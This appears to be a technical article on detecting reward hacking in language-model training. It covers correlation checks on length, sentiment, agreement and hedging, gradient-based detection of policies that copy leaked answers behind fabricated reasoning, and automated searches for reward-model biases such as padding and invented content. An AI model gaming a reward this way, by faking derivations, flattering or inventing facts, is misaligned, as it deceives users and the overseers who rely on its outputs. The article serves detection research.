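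The format test rarely detected reward hacking through agreement. It caught 11.7 per cent of 150 constructed examples of sycophancy, not far above the false-alarm rate. This is to be expected, since turning a flattering paragraph into bullet points doesn't remove the flattery. Tracking the correlation between judge scores and human ratings caught 67.1 per cent, but it costs far more because it requires new human ratings.

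Another option is to flag responses whose G is above a running 90th percentile instead of a fixed threshold. This did about as well as the fixed threshold on the labelled data. But it would flag about a tenth of responses even if the policy never hacked the reward, so it is better for choosing which responses to read than for deciding whether the policy is hacking.

### A procedure for setting and using the threshold

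1. Measure the starting model. Before training, draw eight responses to each of several hundred prompts, sorted by type of task. For each feature, record the mean, the standard deviation within prompts, the average within-prompt correlation with reward, and the slope.

2. Choose a minimum effect. Decide how many extra tokens, or how many percentage points of agreement with wrong users, would matter, and convert this into a correlation. If informed readers also favour the feature, apply the limit to the difference between the reward model and the readers.

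3. Compute an interval by resampling prompts. Suppose the limit for length is 0.18 in either direction, and 400 prompts give a margin of 0.05. A correlation of 0.25 deserves a flag, because the whole interval from 0.20 to 0.30 is beyond the limit. A correlation of 0.05 doesn't. At 0.16 the interval includes the limit, so the answer is to draw more prompts.

4. Test the threshold on the stored scores. Shuffling the rewards among the responses to each prompt destroys any real relation, so repeating the check on many shuffled copies shows how often it raises a false alarm. Then add a small bonus for the feature to the real rewards, as in CHERRL, and increase it until the check raises a flag. This shows how large a change in the reward the check can detect, and it requires no training.

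5. Repeat the measurements at a few checkpoints chosen in advance. Use fresh responses, and confirm any alarm on new prompts. Compare the means and slopes with those of the starting model as well as the correlations, since a large shift in average length is a reason to investigate even if the correlation has dropped.

6. Give flagged cases to human readers. They should see pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ in the feature, without the rewards, and judge which response is better. For agreement and hedging, some of the questions should have known answers. Including some pairs from prompts that raised no alarm also gives an estimate of how much the threshold misses.

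## Reward hacking that the four features do not show

A lack of correlation between reward and length, sentiment, agreement or hedging is weak evidence against reward hacking if hacked responses look just like honest ones, or if the reward model gives higher scores for a feature that nobody measured.

### Right answers without the reasoning

Developers often train models on mathematics and programming with automatic checkers, which reward a correct final answer regardless of the reasoning before it. If a prompt reveals the answer, the model can learn to copy it and write a plausible derivation that leads to it.

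Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied this kind of hacking on three tasks. They put the correct answers to mathematics problems in the prompts, disguised as problem IDs, and planted a similar leak in programming tasks. The third task was a set of multiple-choice logic questions, which needed no leak because a model can sometimes guess the right answer.

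The mathematics policy, which started from the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, came to depend on the leak. It answered 67.9 per cent of test problems correctly when the prompt contained the answer, but genuinely solved only 5.7 per cent. The same model trained without the leak solved 48.4 per cent.

To tell genuine responses from hacked ones, Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. They counted a response as genuine if the policy was right with either hint, and as hacked if it was right only with the correct hint. This resembles the test for agreement with users who are wrong, but a measure of agreement would miss the copying, because a problem ID contains no opinion to agree with. For the logic questions, they used GPT-5 to check whether the reasoning supported the answer.

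The table compares the size of the responses. Each cell gives the figure for hacked responses, then the figure for genuine ones.

| Task and training step | Responses | Mean characters | Mean words | Mean sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, step 5 | 226 / 32 | 2,382 / 2,263 | 441 / 431 | 56.4 / 54.6 |
| Logic, step 10 | 201 / 47 | 2,223 / 2,171 | 410 / 394 | 51.7 / 50.4 |
| Mathematics, step 5 | 109 / 261 | 1,538 / 1,461 | 299 / 288 | 32.5 / 29.5 |
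| Mathematics, step 10 | 69 / 325 | 1,417 / 1,496 | 282 / 292 | 26.6 / 28.2 |

The word counts differ by only 2 to 4 per cent. In mathematics, hacked responses were slightly longer at step 5 and slightly shorter at step 10, so a correlation with length learned at step 5 would have the wrong sign at step 10.

AUROC is a common measure of how well length separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen hacked response is longer than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table contains only averages, but if word counts in each group were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, ranking by length would give AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.55.

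A bigger difference in length wouldn't necessarily help. Hacked and genuine solutions both receive full reward, so a correlation with reward mainly compares right final answers with wrong ones. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Space* that incorrect answers from reasoning models are often longer, so length could correlate negatively with reward simply because the policy writes more on problems it finds hard.

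Braun and colleagues estimate a model's uncertainty by measuring how far its internal state points towards words of doubt and away from words of certainty. Many uncertainty estimates partly track length, so they report results with and without controlling for length. They also offer preliminary evidence that the same method can detect reward hacking. Any such detector needs a comparison with ranking by length alone, because otherwise a good score may only mean that hacked responses were longer in that dataset.

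They add that doubt can arise midway through a derivation and not show in a confident final answer, so a hedging measure applied only to the final answer would miss it. Wang and colleagues did not measure hedging, sentiment or agreement, so their table rules out only text size as a useful signal. Hedging might still be useful if, for example, a policy that guesses expresses more doubt in its reasoning.

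### A detector based on gradients

Wang and colleagues' own detector, GRIFT, uses gradients instead of surface features. For each response, it computes the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. To save computation, it uses only five layers of the network and compresses the result to 1,024 numbers. It then groups responses with similar gradients into two clusters. GPT-5.3 reads the 16 most typical responses from each cluster, and GRIFT labels the cluster with fewer apparently genuine responses "hacked".

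Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with two other detectors. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at several points and makes the model answer, since a right answer after very little reasoning suggests a shortcut. The other is a language model that reads the reasoning for signs of cheating. The table gives approximate F1 scores.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
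| Programming | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, early steps | 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

F1 scores depend on how common hacking is. Hacked responses made up 88 per cent of the logic sample at step 5, so a detector that flagged every response would score 0.93 if hacking is the positive class. A score of 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing what flagging every response would score on the same sample.

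GRIFT also works poorly once hacking is widespread. At step 20 of the mathematics run, when hacking had reached 92 per cent, the score fell to 0.16 because the clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size.

Even a model as strong as GPT-5.3 missed much of the hacking when it read the responses. At step 150 of the programming run, it judged every response it read from one cluster to be genuine, but the test with changed hints showed that only 55 per cent of that cluster was genuine. It still picked the right cluster, because only 8.5 per cent of the other was genuine.

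GRIFT was accurate enough to improve training. Wang and colleagues stopped the mathematics run at step 10, collected responses with correct answers, and fine-tuned the policy on those that GRIFT rated as genuine. The share of test problems the policy genuinely solved rose from 30.5 to 37.1 per cent, compared with 32.0 per cent when they chose correct responses at random.

GRIFT requires access to the policy's parameters, while the correlation check requires only responses and rewards. If developers know where a leak might be, changing the hint is simpler than using either method.

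### Features that nobody listed

Measuring these four features can't reveal a reward model's preference for any other feature. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Atticus Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy use a language model to propose possible biases in plain language and refine them over several rounds. The search recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented content.

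The check would miss a preference for extra spaces, because they don't change the word count, sentiment, agreement or hedging. A preference for invented content is more serious, and the check's results could easily be misleading. A made-up statistic adds words and makes a response sound confident, so the check might find weak correlations between reward and both length and unhedged wording. A developer who responded with a length penalty would leave the preference for invented content in place, and finding that preference requires someone to check the facts.

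The three researchers also found evidence that refining candidates works better than proposing many at once and keeping the best, possibly because first guesses are too broad. For example, "messy formatting" might have no clear relation to reward, even if the narrower "redundant spacing" does.

### Editing the text to test a candidate

Two other systems from 2026 search for candidates and then test them with counterfactual pairs, editing the text to see whether the score moves.

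*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a line of Python code that returns true or false. The main dataset was MNLI, where a classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One pattern is that the second sentence has more than 1.5 times as many words as the first.

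GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. Ravuru and Srivastava tested these on one part of the data, then on another, and kept the ten that ranked highest on strength, coverage and precision. GPT-4o then edited examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models directly. It trains a language model, the explainer, to compare two responses, knowing which has the higher reward, and to describe behaviours that might explain the difference. A second language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A behaviour passes both tests if adding it raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. The results are then used to train the explainer.

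| | UNMASK | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Texts with labels | Pairs of responses with rewards |
| Form of a candidate | A true-or-false rule in code | A sentence describing a behaviour |
| Edit | Remove the pattern, keep the correct label | Add the behaviour to one response, remove it from the other |
| Candidates that failed | 1 of 10 on BERT, 4 of 10 on RoBERTa, 13 of 13 on sentiment | 52–62% |

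The researchers trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers. The patterns that passed on both models include well-known shortcuts, such as treating words shared by two sentences as a sign that one follows from the other.

The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label pairs words like "always" in one sentence with words like "never" in the other, and has an odds ratio of 10 for contradiction. The test did not show that either classifier depends on this pattern. But only 27 examples were usable, so the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, and the classifiers may still depend on it.

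In two sets of film reviews, words such as "superb" and "stupid" predicted the label well, with odds ratios of about 5 on average, but removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that such words correlate with the label because they express what the task measures. The edits that removed these words had to keep a negative review negative, so other negative wording remained for BERT to use. BERT evidently didn't depend on any one group of words, but it could still have relied on sentiment words as a whole.

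The explainers in RewardExplainer had already learned from earlier tests, but only 38 to 48 per cent of their candidate explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o. Most plausible explanations therefore failed the test. If any change counted and the edits raised or lowered the reward at random, a quarter would pass by chance, so it is sensible to require a minimum change.

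A behaviour can pass the test without being a fault. One candidate was answering the question directly before giving context. The prompt was a question about why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response was muddled about whether they have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" raised that response's reward from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit made the answer more direct but also corrected it, and a good reward model should reward both.

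He and colleagues then examined 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, and identified six behaviours that could be reward hacking. The second column gives the likely result of the four-feature check.

| Behaviour | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Padding | Greater length |
| More assertive wording | Less hedging |
| Precise statements of uncertainty | More hedging |
| Restating the user's situation | Somewhat greater length |
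| Adding related topics nobody asked about | Greater length |
| More formal or polished wording | Probably nothing |

Assertive wording lowers a hedging measure and precise statements of uncertainty raise it, so a reward model that favoured both could show no correlation with hedging. In the example of precise uncertainty, the response includes a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" in its estimate, a figure with no basis in the prompt.

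He and colleagues also made training data by adding the behaviours to rejected responses, so that the reward model would learn to ignore them. This raised RM-Mistral-7B's score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 per cent, so knowing the specific behaviours accounted for less than a third of the gain.

### The cost of a wider search

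Testing more candidate patterns produces more chance findings, as does repeating tests at many checkpoints. UNMASK compared 172 patterns with three labels, which makes 516 tests. At the 5 per cent level, about 26 of them would look significant by chance alone.

Ravuru and Srivastava used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts every result up to the last one that satisfies

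p-value ≤ (rank / number of tests) × 0.05

The largest p-value that passed in their data was about 0.004. Dividing 0.05 by 516 would have been stricter, requiring a p-value below 0.0001.

Searching many features also exaggerates the correlation of the best one found. Suppose a developer measures 500 features, all unrelated to reward, on the same 400 independent responses. Each correlation has a standard error of 0.05, but the largest of the 500 will typically be about 0.15. That feature's correlation on new responses would probably be close to zero.

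Refining candidates over several rounds makes this problem worse, because each round can fit them more closely to the same data. The final measurement should therefore use prompts that were not part of the search.

Testing on new data can't remove every misleading result. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran their search on the preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench2, without testing any reward model. On new data, responses that named a house from the Harry Potter books were still more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 3.6. They attribute this to noise from one topic. The same was true of refusals of requests for personal information, with an odds ratio of 161, but refusing may well be the right answer to those requests.

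Editing responses could show whether a reward model favours house names or refusals in general, but not whether it should.

The edits are fairly cheap. A full UNMASK run on MNLI cost $9.54 in language model fees, including $6.89 for writing the edits. A human reviewer found that 94 out of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label. Edits to long responses are likely to cost more and to change other features besides the intended one.

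### Where the four features remain useful

The four features work best when the reward depends on an impression of a written answer, whether the reward comes from a reward model trained on human choices or from an LLM judge. Padding, flattery and unjustified confidence all change the wording, and responses to the same prompt usually differ in how much of each they contain. The features can also be used to track a known bias through training with few resources.

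An occasional open search is a useful addition to the routine check, especially before training against a new reward model. It can find preferences for spacing or polished wording that the routine check would miss, and the developer can then add the confirmed ones to that check.

When the reward depends only on a final answer or a test result, it is better to remove or change the suspected leak and score the policy again. A drop in score as large as the mathematics policy's would be obvious without analysing its wording.
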